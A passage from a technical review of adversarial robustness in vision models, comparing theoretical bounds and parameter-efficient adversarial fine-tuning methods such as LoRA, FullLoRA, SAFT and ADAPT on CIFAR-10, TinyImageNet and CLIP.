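accuracy under L1 = ½(1 + q − p)

and the two add up to 1 whatever p and q are. These are the accuracies under two particular attacks within the budgets. The strongest attacks can only do more harm, so the sum can't exceed 100%.

A second theorem replaces the L1 attacker with one who rotates or shifts the picture. The features form a grid, the strong feature is slightly noisy, and the attacker can move it to any of N positions, where it is hard to find among the weak ones. Any classifier's error, averaged over this attack and the L-infinity attack, is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. For shifts of up to three pixels, N is 49. With α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% under the L-infinity attack and another has an error below 10% under the shifts, but every classifier averages an error of roughly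 42.5% or more over the two.

### Real pictures are less strict

These theorems depend on data built so that each attacker can completely erase one kind of evidence. But a photograph of a frog contains many clues to its class, and some of them may survive both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

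Their own experiments on CIFAR-10 show a much milder trade-off than the artificial problem. A network trained only on L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 reached 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only on L1 changes of up to about 7.8 reached 66.2%. They trained a third network on whichever attack did more harm to each picture. Its accuracies against the two attacks averaged 64.1%, for a total of about 128%, well above the artificial problem's limit of 100%. It classified 61.1% of pictures correctly under both attacks, about five points below the 66.2% that would have been possible without any trade-off.

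The results for rotations and shifts are even stronger evidence. A network trained only on L-infinity attacks had a union accuracy of 8.7% over the two threats, and one trained only on rotations and shifts had 0.0%. Training on both gave 65.7%. So robustness fails to transfer on CIFAR-10 mostly because training on one threat doesn't find the networks that resist both, even though they exist.

Even these networks are weaker against an attacker who mixes the two threats. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the budget on a rotation or shift and the rest on an L-infinity change, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes in the same way lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that for linear classifiers, mixing norm attacks is no more effective than using the stronger one, for the same reason that the points between two norm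 balls are safe.

A network trained on MNIST against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 learned to resist only that norm. Its first-layer filters output nothing until a pixel's brightness passes 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L-infinity attacker, who can change each pixel by at most 0.3, can't get a signal through these filters. But an L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can push about 40 pixels past the threshold. The network's accuracy was 91.4% under L-infinity attacks and 11.3% under L2 attacks.

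The same filters hid the weakness. A black pixel is below the threshold, where the gradient is zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels PGD should brighten. The network looked robust to gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, and only gradient-free attacks revealed the weakness. Anyone who tests a fine-tuned model in a new norm with PGD alone could wrongly report that its robustness transferred.

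### Predicting the loss under an unseen threat

Since real data permit some transfer, it would be useful to predict how much a given network will show. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) derives an upper bound on the loss under a new threat. The source, S, is the threat model used in training, and the target, T, is the one the attacker uses. T must contain S, so studying an L2 attack on a network trained against L-infinity attacks means setting T to the union of the L2 and L-infinity balls.

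They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of h over a threat model is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

V(h, T) = E [ max over x′, x″ ∈ T(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

If L_S and L_T are the network's average worst-case losses under the two threat models, then

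L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

σ limits how far g can stretch a difference between features, and ρ limits how much the loss can change when the class scores change. For any picture, take the most harmful version in T and the most harmful version in S. Both belong to T, so their features can't be further apart than the variation over T. The classifier multiplies that distance by at most σ, and the loss multiplies the result by at most ρ.

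This inequality is no use before the new attack appears, because V(h, T) depends on it. Dai and colleagues therefore add an assumption. They suppose that there is an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, for which

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

for every feature extractor in the class under consideration. They call s an expansion function. If it exists, a developer who makes the features vary less over the source also lowers the limit on the loss under the target, without knowing what the target is. They built a training method on this idea, which adds a penalty for variation.

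Whether s exists depends on which extractors the class includes. The team proved that it exists for linear extractors and norm balls if each extractor's condition number is at most B. The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that the extractor stretches any direction. On CIFAR-10, going from L2 changes of 0.5 to a target that adds L-infinity changes of 8/255, their formula gives s a slope of 3.5 × B, where 3.5 is the corner distance of 1.74 divided by 0.5. Going from the L-infinity changes to a target that adds the L2 changes, the slope is 55 × B. Most of that is because the proof is loose, since the formula gives the same slope when the target adds nothing.

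Ordinary training has no expansion function s because its source contains only the unaltered picture. The variation over that one picture is zero for every network, which gives no information about the variation over a larger set. Adversarially trained networks can have the same problem. On a black pixel, the MNIST threshold filter has no variation inside the L-infinity ball but a lot outside it. If every feature were like that, no function with s(0) = 0 could relate the two variations. Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether s exists for neural networks in general.

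They estimated it instead. For each of two source threats, they measured the source and target variation of 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, drew the lowest straight line through the origin with no points above it, and used that line to predict losses. In the results below, which are only some of those reported, the targets include the source, and StAdv is the attack that shifts pixels slightly.

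| Source | Penalty on variation | Target adds | Predicted limit on loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | No | L2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | No | StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Yes | L2, 0.5 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | Yes | StAdv | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| L2, 0.5 | No | L2, 1.0 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| L2, 0.5 | Yes | L2, 1.0 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. The first four limits are higher than that, so they don't rule out a network that does no better than guessing, even in the first row, where adding L2 changes didn't raise the loss. The last two limits are low enough to be informative, but the measured losses exceed them, so at least one of the estimates used to calculate them was too low. The bound is a poor predictor of the loss under a particular attack. It has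 been more useful for guiding training, though not for every target. The networks trained with the penalty had lower losses under StAdv and under the larger L2 budget, but when the target added L2 changes to L-infinity ones, the loss was higher with the penalty (1.27) than without it (0.93).

A network can also have a small gap between the two losses and still be inaccurate. For example, a network that gives the same output for every image has no variation and no gap, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

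*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the bound that doesn't require the target to contain the source, so it is better suited to comparing L-infinity with L2 or with rotations. It bounds the difference between a network's losses under any two attacks. That limit depends on how far each attack can move the class scores from those of the unaltered picture, plus a term that shrinks as the number of test pictures grows. But half of the main term comes from the new attack, so a developer can't calculate the bound in advance.

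### If only a low-rank update is trained

In a single layer with LoRA, the frozen matrix W₀ and the trained product BA act together, and a change δ in the layer's input changes its output by

W₀δ + BAδ

When Aδ is zero, the layer responds exactly as it did in the backbone. For a rank-32 update to a layer with 768 inputs, this holds in at least 736 of the 768 input dimensions, whereas full training can change the response in all of them. If an unseen attack reached this layer only through the unaffected dimensions, adversarial training with LoRA would neither help nor hurt there. This argument is much weaker for a whole network, because updates to earlier layers change what later layers receive, and the nonlinear steps between layers mix the dimensions.

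The size of the update matters as well as its rank. For one linear layer, the variation after fine-tuning differs from the backbone's by at most the variation of BA:

V(W₀, T) − V(BA, T) ≤ V(W₀ + BA, T) ≤ V(W₀, T) + V(BA, T)

A small update can't make the layer much more or less sensitive to an unseen attack. The backbone that Yuan and colleagues adapted misclassified every image under PGD, so a useful update has to be large in the directions that PGD exploits. The training objective doesn't constrain its effect in other directions. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) studies language models tuned with LoRA. It uses the norms of A and B to summarise how far fine-tuning has moved a model, but warns that these norms alone don't explain robustness.

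The number of trained weights could affect Dai and colleagues' bound through the expansion function, which has to hold for every extractor in the class. LoRA can reach only some of the networks that full fine-tuning can reach from the same backbone, so an expansion function that works for full fine-tuning also works for LoRA. LoRA may also allow a lower expansion function, which would lower the predicted limit. But with fewer networks to choose from, the smallest source variation that training can achieve may be higher, which would raise the limit. Theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. The published estimates of s don't settle this either, because they come from ResNet-18 networks in which adversarial training updated all the weights.

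The theorem of Tramèr and Boneh applies to every classifier, so in their artificial problem a LoRA model faces the same limit of 100% as any other. Neither result depends on how a network got its weights. Once a developer adds BA to W₀, a LoRA model is an ordinary network, with the same robust accuracy and the same variation as if full training had produced those weights. Any difference in transfer must come from which networks the two kinds of training produce, and finding that out takes experiments.

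## How robust are models when only a small part of their weights is adversarially trained?

On CIFAR-10, adversarially training only the LoRA modules gives about 94% of the robust accuracy of training all the weights. Yuan and colleagues at one laboratory and Wang and colleagues at another both measured this on ViT-B, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack as the strongest test. To close the remaining gap, Yuan and colleagues propose FullLoRA, and Wang and colleagues propose Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT).

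| Laboratory | Method | Trained weights | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Full training | 85.15 million | 82.83% | 48.26% |
| Yuan and colleagues | LoRA | 4.72 million | 84.11% | 45.13% |
| Yuan and colleagues | FullLoRA | 4.85 million | 87.16% | 46.97% |
| Wang and colleagues | Full training | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 38.63% |
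| Wang and colleagues | SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 41.61% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, both teams' ImageNet backbones scored 0% under AutoAttack, so the adversarial fine-tuning supplied all of the robustness in the table.

As under PGD, the absolute numbers depend heavily on which laboratory ran the experiment, so only comparisons within one paper are very informative about a method. Even plain LoRA in the first paper beats all three of the second paper's models in the table by at least 3.5 points. Without an attack, LoRA is slightly more accurate than full training in the first paper but 5.5 points less accurate in the second.

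### FullLoRA: more modules, each with its own normalisation

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, and its first layer, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in ViT-B). Twelve further layers process these lists. Each has an attention block, which passes information between patches, and a feed-forward block, which works on one patch at a time. A classification head then produces the class scores. Before each block, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a patch's list and divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a trained scale and adds a trained bias.

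Yuan and colleagues compared an ordinary ViT-B with an adversarially trained one and found that the scales and biases of layer normalisation differed especially strongly. Plain LoRA leaves both frozen. They therefore put a new, trainable normalisation in front of the low-rank branch and called the result LNLoRA:

h = Wx + BA( α · (x − μ)/σ + β )

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, and α and β are the new scales and biases. The frozen path, Wx, is unchanged.

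Plain LoRA could have learned the effect of the new scales α directly, because multiplying the columns of A by α gives another matrix of the same size. The real additions are a constant term, BAβ, and the division by σ, which gives the branch inputs of a similar size for every patch. Because σ changes from patch to patch, BA can't be added into W after training, so the branch has to stay in the network. Yuan and colleagues found the extra computation negligible.

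Plain LoRA puts these modules only in the attention and feed-forward blocks, while FullLoRA also puts them in the patch embedding and the classification head. In an experiment that made the changes one by one, extending plain modules to those two places raised AutoAttack accuracy from 45.13% to 46.26%, and adding the normalisation raised it to 46.94%. Most of the gain thus came from the two extra places, which took only about 50,000 more weights.

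When Wang and colleagues ran LNLoRA as a baseline, it beat their plain LoRA by only 0.44 points under AutoAttack (39.07% against 38.63%). LNLoRA did better than plain LoRA in both laboratories, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Yuan and colleagues also varied how much of the network they trained:

| What they trained | Trained weights | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding only | 0.04 million | 41.14% | 15.13% |
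| Layer normalisation only | 0.04 million | 35.64% | 20.97% |
| Aurora (updates built from a compact decomposition) | 0.09 million | 76.09% | 39.87% |
| FullLoRA, rank 8 | 1.27 million | 84.52% | 45.10% |
| FullLoRA, rank 64 | 9.62 million | 86.82% | 47.12% |
| All weights | 85.15 million | 82.83% | 48.26% |

Training about 1.5% of the weights is enough to reach 93% of the robust accuracy of full training, and training almost eight times as many adds only two points. When few weights are trained, it matters a great deal where they are in the model. Aurora trains about twice as many weights as the first two methods and reaches two to three times their robust accuracy. Among the methods that train many weights, UniPELT trains 11.42 million and reaches only 44.63% robust accuracy, less than FullLoRA at rank 8.

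### SAFT: a fixed selection of the original weights

SAFT adds no modules. It trains some of the backbone's own weights and freezes the rest. To choose them, Wang and colleagues first run one epoch of adversarial training as a calibration. For every weight θᵢ, they record the average size of its gradient on attacked pictures:

sᵢ = E [ | ∂L(θ, x + δ, y) / ∂θᵢ | ]

A large sᵢ means that a small change in that weight would strongly affect the loss under attack. They search the attention and feed-forward matrices and keep the weights with the highest scores. The stated share is 5%, though their results list 3.1 million trained weights for ViT-B, or 3.6%. The selection becomes a mask m, with a 1 for each chosen weight and a 0 for each of the others, and training then follows

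θ ← θ − η · ( m ⊙ ∇L )

where η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A zero in the mask cancels a weight's update. The mask stays the same for all 40 epochs.

SAFT can change relatively few entries of a weight matrix, each independently of the others, so the overall change is sparse but need not have low rank. LoRA can change every entry, but the overall change has rank at most 32.

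On ViT-B and CIFAR-10, SAFT beats full training under AutoAttack by 0.45 points, or 45 of the 10,000 test images, a difference small enough to treat as a tie. SAFT trails full training on two other transformers. It scores 38.47% against 40.53% on the smaller ViT-S, and 33.20% against 35.92% on Swin-B, which computes attention within shifting windows. Wang and colleagues describe the remaining gap on these two networks as about 1%, but under AutoAttack it is 2.1 points on ViT-S and 2.7 on Swin-B.

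The training objective also matters. With MART, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified pictures, full training reaches 44.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 40.50% for SAFT and 38.00% for LoRA. Full training with MART also produces the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Wang and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, although it classifies only 75.91% of unattacked pictures correctly. The claim that SAFT matches full training therefore holds for standard adversarial training of ViT-B but not in general.

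The two papers even have conflicting results on whether LoRA saves time. In the first, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes 11.17 hours with all the weights and 8.10 hours with LoRA. In the second, a LoRA training step takes 46% longer than a full training step, while a SAFT step takes the same time as a full one. Freezing weights can't remove most of the computation in adversarial training, because PGD still backpropagates through the whole network to the input image several times for each update. SAFT does save memory, with a peak of 5.58 GiB compared with 6.55 GiB for full training.

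### The conflict over TinyImageNet

The two laboratories' results for plain LoRA agree fairly well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 ImageNet classes. All figures below are AutoAttack accuracies for ViT-B.

| Dataset | Full training (Yuan) | LoRA (Yuan) | FullLoRA (Yuan) | Full training (Wang) | LoRA (Wang) | SAFT (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
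| CIFAR-10 | 48.26% | 45.13% | 46.97% | 41.16% | 38.63% | 41.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.49% | 22.53% | 25.80% | 22.58% | 19.76% | 21.80% |
| TinyImageNet | 22.07% | 18.42% | 20.80% | 14.92% | 4.89% | 14.34% |

On TinyImageNet, LoRA keeps 83% of full training's robust accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' paper and 33% in Wang and colleagues' paper. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to the low rank, arguing that 32 directions become inadequate as the new task moves away from the backbone's training data, while SAFT can draw on the whole network. If they are right, low-rank training has a serious defect that does not show up on CIFAR-10. Two facts count against their explanation. Yuan and colleagues also used rank 32, and their LoRA model did not collapse. The backbone was trained on ImageNet, and TinyImageNet consists of shrunken ImageNet pictures, so its subject matter is closer to the backbone's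 training data than that of CIFAR-10.

Input size could be the reason. Wang and colleagues use 64×64-pixel images cut into 8×8 patches. Yuan and colleagues give an input size of 224 for TinyImageNet (apparently misprinted as "224×244"), though they also describe the images as downsized to 64×64. Larger inputs would give the model more patches.

The running times suggest that the inputs were alike. Full training in the first paper took 11.17 hours for the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and 22.96 hours for the 100,000 of TinyImageNet, with the same number of epochs on the same type of graphics card, so the time per picture was almost equal. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the time per picture was 2.9 times as long. That fits 224-pixel inputs cut into the usual 16-pixel patches, which give 196 patches, about three times the 64 patches of a CIFAR-10 picture cut into 4-pixel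 squares. By the same reasoning, TinyImageNet pictures also had about 64 patches, the number that Wang and colleagues used. The training code could confirm or refute this inference.

The learning rates differ much more clearly. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full training and 5 for LoRA. Wang and colleagues report only one initial rate, 0.04, so they trained their LoRA models at a rate 125 times lower than Yuan and colleagues did.

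LoRA needs a higher rate than full training because of how it starts. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W. The first step of full training changes W by −ηG. In LoRA, B is zero at first, so A gets no gradient, and B moves by −ηGAᵀ. The effective change to the layer's weights is then

BA = −η · G AᵀA

Suppose A has rank 32 and 768 columns, and its entries start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/768. On average, AᵀA is then 32/768 times the identity matrix, so the first LoRA step is on average 24 times smaller than a full step at the same learning rate. The exact factor depends on A's starting values and on any constant by which the software multiplies BA. Still, the first paper's LoRA learning rate, 50 times its rate for full training, is roughly what one would expect from this calculation.

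The errors are consistent with a LoRA model that stayed too close to its non-robust backbone. On unattacked TinyImageNet images, Wang and colleagues' LoRA model scores 55.53%, slightly above SAFT's 54.40%, so it learned the task but gained hardly any robustness. However, the same low rank did little harm on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a low learning rate alone doesn't explain why TinyImageNet should be so much worse. The recipes also differ in other ways, since full training's robust accuracy is about a third lower in the second paper than in the first.

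The second paper's LoRA baseline was probably undertuned, and 18.42% is probably the better guide to what LoRA can achieve on this dataset. Training LoRA on 64-pixel TinyImageNet at several learning rates between 0.04 and 5 would settle the question and take little compute. Until someone reports those results, SAFT's large advantage over LoRA on TinyImageNet should not count as evidence that sparse updates are better suited to robustness than low-rank ones. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to SAFT's three-point advantage on CIFAR-10.

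### Prompts and adapters for models that read text

Other teams adapt models that connect images with text. The most common, CLIP, has one encoder for images and one for text, each of which produces a list of numbers. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's list with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a frog" and picks the phrase whose list is closest.

Adversarial prompt tuning leaves both encoders frozen and replaces the words "a photo of a" with a sequence of trainable vectors (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*). Because training does not change the image encoder, a given change to a picture moves its features just as far as before. The feature variation in Dai and colleagues' bound therefore does not shrink, and training can only move the text features with which the model compares the picture's features.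 Yang and colleagues consider text prompts insufficient partly for this reason. Their method, CAPT, places trainable vectors in several layers of both encoders and penalises differences between the model's predictions for clean and attacked pictures. It also uses a frozen copy of CLIP as a guide, because prompts trained on a few attacked pictures tend to overfit.

In *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025) train rank-2 LoRA modules in both of CLIP's encoders, using one to 16 images per class. Each iteration of their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, takes τ gradient steps to strengthen a perturbation δ, then one step to update the LoRA matrices A and B. The algorithm as written averages the gradient for δ over a whole batch and carries δ over to the next iteration. Many images therefore share a single perturbation, which is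 a weaker attack than the separate perturbation for each image in Mądry and colleagues' objective.

More attack steps buy robustness at the expense of clean accuracy. These are the results on ImageNet with 16 pictures per class and a ViT-B/16 image encoder:

| Attack steps per update (τ) | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 73.41% | 5.51% |
| 1 | 72.03% | 30.24% |
| 4 | 71.69% | 50.08% |
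| 10 | 67.00% | 57.56% |

Robustness takes more data to learn than the task itself. With one image per class, the same increase in robustness reduces accuracy on unattacked images far more. At τ = 10, that accuracy drops from 70.24% to 42.88%, and PGD accuracy reaches only 22.38%.

These PGD figures are not comparable with the CIFAR-10 results. The budget is 10 in training but 2 in the PGD test, apparently on the colour scale of 0 to 255, so the test allows perturbations only a quarter as large as a budget of 8/255 would. Ghiasvand and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges to a point where the worst-case loss is nearly flat. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation δ, so that the attacker's problem has a single peak. Real networks may not satisfy this assumption, and even a flat point may not be robust. A later version of *Few-Shot Adversarial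 Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* claims higher robustness than adversarial prompt tuning.

AdvLoRA changes the starting values of LoRA. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models through Low-Rank Adaptation*, apply it to BLIP, a model that finds the right caption for a picture and the right picture for a caption. Their method has three steps:

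1. It sorts the columns of each frozen matrix W₀ into as many clusters as the rank (10), and uses the cluster centres and the distances to them as the first values of the two low-rank matrices.
2. It adjusts the two matrices until their product is close to W₀.
3. During adversarial training, it multiplies the low-rank branch by a trainable number, which controls how strongly the branch acts.

AdvLoRA starts with an approximate copy of the frozen weights instead of zero, so the update begins along directions that the backbone already uses.

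On the MSCOCO captions dataset, AdvLoRA's average recall (the share of searches with a correct result among the first few) is 76.12% under attack, compared with 73.65% for full adversarial training and 57.71% for plain LoRA with adversarial training. Plain LoRA scores slightly higher without adversarial training, at 58.44%. This again suggests that the baseline may have been poorly tuned, and Ji and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00001, for this dataset.

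The attack budget is also only 1/255, with three PGD steps. The fully trained model's recall is 71.65% on unattacked pictures and higher under attack, which should not happen. The paper is inconsistent about whether the unattacked figure comes from MSCOCO or a second dataset, Flickr30K, but the attacked figure is higher in both cases (73.65% and 76.02%). These results support the conclusion that LoRA can give BLIP some protection against very small changes, but they are too unreliable to show that it beats full training.

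### What the backbone contributes

AutoLoRa trains a LoRA branch on ordinary images and the backbone on adversarial ones, so that the two objectives don't compete for the same weights. Ji and colleagues point out that this changes all the parameters, so the method isn't parameter-efficient despite its name. AutoLoRa also starts from a backbone that is already robust. Its results therefore show what adversarial training preserves, and provide little evidence of how much robustness can be created by training a few weights.

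*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called RoLI, which *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) summarises. RoLI starts with adversarial linear probing, which freezes a robust backbone and adversarially trains only a new classification head, and then trains all the weights from that starting point. Starting with a random head would at first send large, uninformative gradients into the backbone and could damage its robustness. Hua and colleagues argue that the backbone must already be robust, because adversarial linear probing fails dramatically on an ordinary one. Like a text prompt in CLIP, a new head can't repair features that the attacker can move almost at will.

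FullLoRA and SAFT show that changes inside an ordinary backbone can make a model robust when training a new head does not, but they show this on CIFAR-10, where the classes are easy to tell apart. Ngnawé and colleagues tested ordinary backbones on harder tasks, such as distinguishing aircraft models, and found that adversarial fine-tuning often severely reduced accuracy even on unattacked images. At a budget of 4/255, clean accuracy fell by at least 10% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. They traced the damage to a delay in learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch, but at 4/255 it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech (varied objects), around epoch 25 on Cars and only after epoch 30 on Aircraft.

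Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with a budget of zero so that the model first learns the task. After some epochs, the budget increases linearly to the target and stays there for the final epochs. Some results at 4/255 follow, with accuracy on unattacked images before the slash and accuracy under attack after it.

| Backbone and dataset | Fixed budget | Epsilon-Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, Aircraft | 6.40% / 2.80% | 58.60% / 13.20% |
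| ViT, Caltech | 68.14% / 41.64% | 78.73% / 41.69% |
| ViT, Dogs | 56.40% / 19.97% | 70.69% / 15.69% |
| CLIP's ViT, Cars | 4.90% / 3.00% | 86.70% / 58.60% |

Across six backbones and five datasets, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 cases. Accuracy under attack rose in 21 cases and fell in nine, by at most 5.3 points. It fell where the fixed budget had already worked reasonably well. This makes sense because a schedule spends fewer epochs at full strength. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore prefer to judge models by expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. The schedule scored higher on this measure in every case at 4/255.

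They updated all the weights in these experiments, so the benefit for LoRA or SAFT is a guess, though a reasonable one. Both methods involve the same conflict between learning a task and resisting an attack, with fewer trainable weights to resolve it. However, the delay doesn't explain the LoRA result on TinyImageNet. The delay makes a model do badly on unattacked images, but Wang and colleagues' LoRA model did well on them and failed only under attack.

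## Does that robustness hold against stronger attacks and larger budgets in the same norm?

Models adversarially trained with LoRA resist new attack algorithms about as well as models with every weight trained, when the norm and budget stay the same. Adversarially trained prompts have done worse. On CIFAR-10, some prompt-tuned models scored 90% under a standard attack but 3% under one that accounted for the prompts. Most of the evidence on larger budgets comes from models with every weight trained, and their robustness falls quickly as the budget grows.

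### New algorithms within the same budget

Yuan and colleagues trained FullLoRA, the version of LoRA with modules throughout the transformer, on examples from ten-step PGD. They then attacked it in six ways, each time with a budget of 8/255. They give no separate budget for training, so it was presumably 8/255 as well. These are the results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Full training | LoRA | FullLoRA |
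|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.83% | 84.11% | 87.16% |
| ZOO | 61.38% | 56.79% | 59.46% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.85% | 49.96% | 51.50% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 52.56% | 49.74% | 51.04% |
| CW, 20 steps | 50.26% | 47.14% | 50.36% |
| BPDA | 49.63% | 45.71% | 47.65% |
| AutoAttack | 48.26% | 45.13% | 46.97% |

The two PGD attacks use the same algorithm as the attack used in training, but with more steps. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowers FullLoRA's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

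CW also takes small steps through the ball, but it raises a different quantity. PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scores of all the classes. CW raises the gap between the highest wrong score and the score of the correct class y:

max over j ≠ y of ( zⱼ − z_y )

Here zⱼ is the network's score for class j. The network makes a mistake as soon as this gap is positive.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, one that searches for the nearest boundary between classes, and one that adds random squares of colour without using gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. FullLoRA has no component with unusable gradients for BPDA to replace, so BPDA is an ordinary gradient attack here.

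ZOO has to estimate the gradient. It raises and lowers one colour value by a small amount h and compares the two losses:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

where eᵢ stands for a change to colour value i alone. A complete estimate for one CIFAR-10 picture takes 6,144 queries to the network, while PGD gets the exact gradient from a single backward pass.

As with plain LoRA, FullLoRA scores higher under ZOO because ZOO is a weaker attack. Its AutoAttack score is 12.5 points lower, so ZOO failed on at least 12.5% of the test images even though a harmful change existed within the budget. ZOO is still a useful check on PGD because it doesn't use the model's gradients. If ZOO had done more damage than PGD, PGD's gradients would probably have been unreliable. However, ZOO did less damage than PGD to every model in the comparison.

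Training few weights did not make these models more specialised to PGD. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD with FullLoRA, 4.8 points lower with LoRA and 4.6 points lower with full training. On ImageNet, the drops were 2.9, 3.3 and 4.3 points, respectively. These results come from one laboratory, but Wang and colleagues' LoRA model also lost only 3.0 points on CIFAR-10.

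Even AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples that other attacks find. The Aurora model scores 39.87% under AutoAttack but 38.50% under CW and 37.21% under BPDA. The lowest score is the best available estimate of its robustness.

All six attacks search the same L-infinity ball, so none of them shows how FullLoRA would cope with an L2 attack or a rotation.

### Prompts that only looked robust

Prompt tuning leaves a vision transformer frozen and adds trainable vectors, which the model processes together with the image patches. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) found that testing with standard attacks can badly overstate the robustness of such models.

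Let f(x) be the network's output without the prompts and f(θ, x) its output with the prompts θ. The standard attack in their experiments followed the gradient of the loss for f(x). But the model in use is f(θ, x), whose gradient can point in a different direction, so their adaptive attack runs PGD on the loss for f(θ, x).

The tests used ViT-B and CIFAR-10. In the table, "every layer" means that the patch embedding was also trained. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions for clean and attacked images.

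| Prompts in | Training | No attack | FGSM, prompts ignored | PGD, prompts ignored | PGD, prompts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Standard adversarial | 93.21% | 78.92% | 87.62% | 1.15% |
| Every layer | Standard adversarial | 94.84% | 82.49% | 90.30% | 3.04% |
| First layer | TRADES | 89.79% | 79.65% | 84.87% | 1.01% |
| Every layer | TRADES | 92.64% | 85.93% | 89.65% | 3.17% |

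The last two columns use the same number of PGD steps, but the attacker in the last column computes the gradient for the right network, and almost all of the robustness disappears.

Training had the same flaw as testing, because it used images made to fool the network without prompts. The inner maximization in the training objective therefore attacked a different model from the one being trained. The prompts learned to resist those images but gained little robustness to other perturbations in the same norm ball.

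Eskandar and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation, also known as gradient masking, and some of the usual warning signs were present. One-step FGSM did more damage than ten-step PGD, although extra steps should help an attacker who has the right gradient. They also ran two black-box attacks on the model with standard adversarial training and prompts in every layer. RayS, which repeatedly queries the target model and needs only the predicted label, reduced its accuracy to 5.06%. AdaEA, which builds its examples on other, normally trained networks, left it at 66.55%, so the model resisted those examples far better than examples made for it.

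This masking is milder than in the rounding defence described earlier, because the defended model's own gradient works very well for the attack. The only mistake was computing that gradient without the prompts. Under a strict reading of the white-box threat model, the "adaptive" attack is ordinary PGD.

Their remedy, ADAPT, also includes the prompts when generating adversarial training examples. It adds the loss on clean images to a weighted loss on attacked ones and trains 820,000 weights, about 1% of the model. With cross-entropy as the adversarial loss, its accuracy is 79.05% without an attack, 38.27% under adaptive PGD and 43.05% under RayS. PGD now lowers accuracy more than RayS does, as expected when the gradients are reliable.

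The paper's headline figure of about 40% robust accuracy is for ten-step PGD. AutoAttack lowers it a great deal, but it also does so for full training with TRADES:

| Dataset | ADAPT, PGD | ADAPT, AutoAttack | Full training, PGD | Full training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.27% | 19.90% | 54.19% | 36.48% |
| Imagenette | 31.34% | 13.81% | 53.40% | 16.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.15% | 7.92% | 32.89% | 9.99% |

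Under AutoAttack, ADAPT keeps a smaller share of its PGD accuracy than full training does on CIFAR-10 (52% compared with 67%), but a larger share on the other two datasets, so these results don't show that prompts are consistently less robust to new algorithms. The AutoAttack figures are hard to trust, because full training loses 37 points on Imagenette in this table, while Yuan and colleagues' fully trained ViT-B lost 1.2 points on the same dataset. The discrepancy is difficult to explain because Eskandar and colleagues give no numerical budget for any of their attacks.

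The position of the prompts matters as well as their number. Accuracy under adaptive PGD was 18.34% with 96 prompt vectors all in the first layer, and 25.68% with the same number spread over eight layers. The team suggests that prompts in the first layer only add to the input of a feature extractor that stays vulnerable, while prompts in later layers change the extractor itself.
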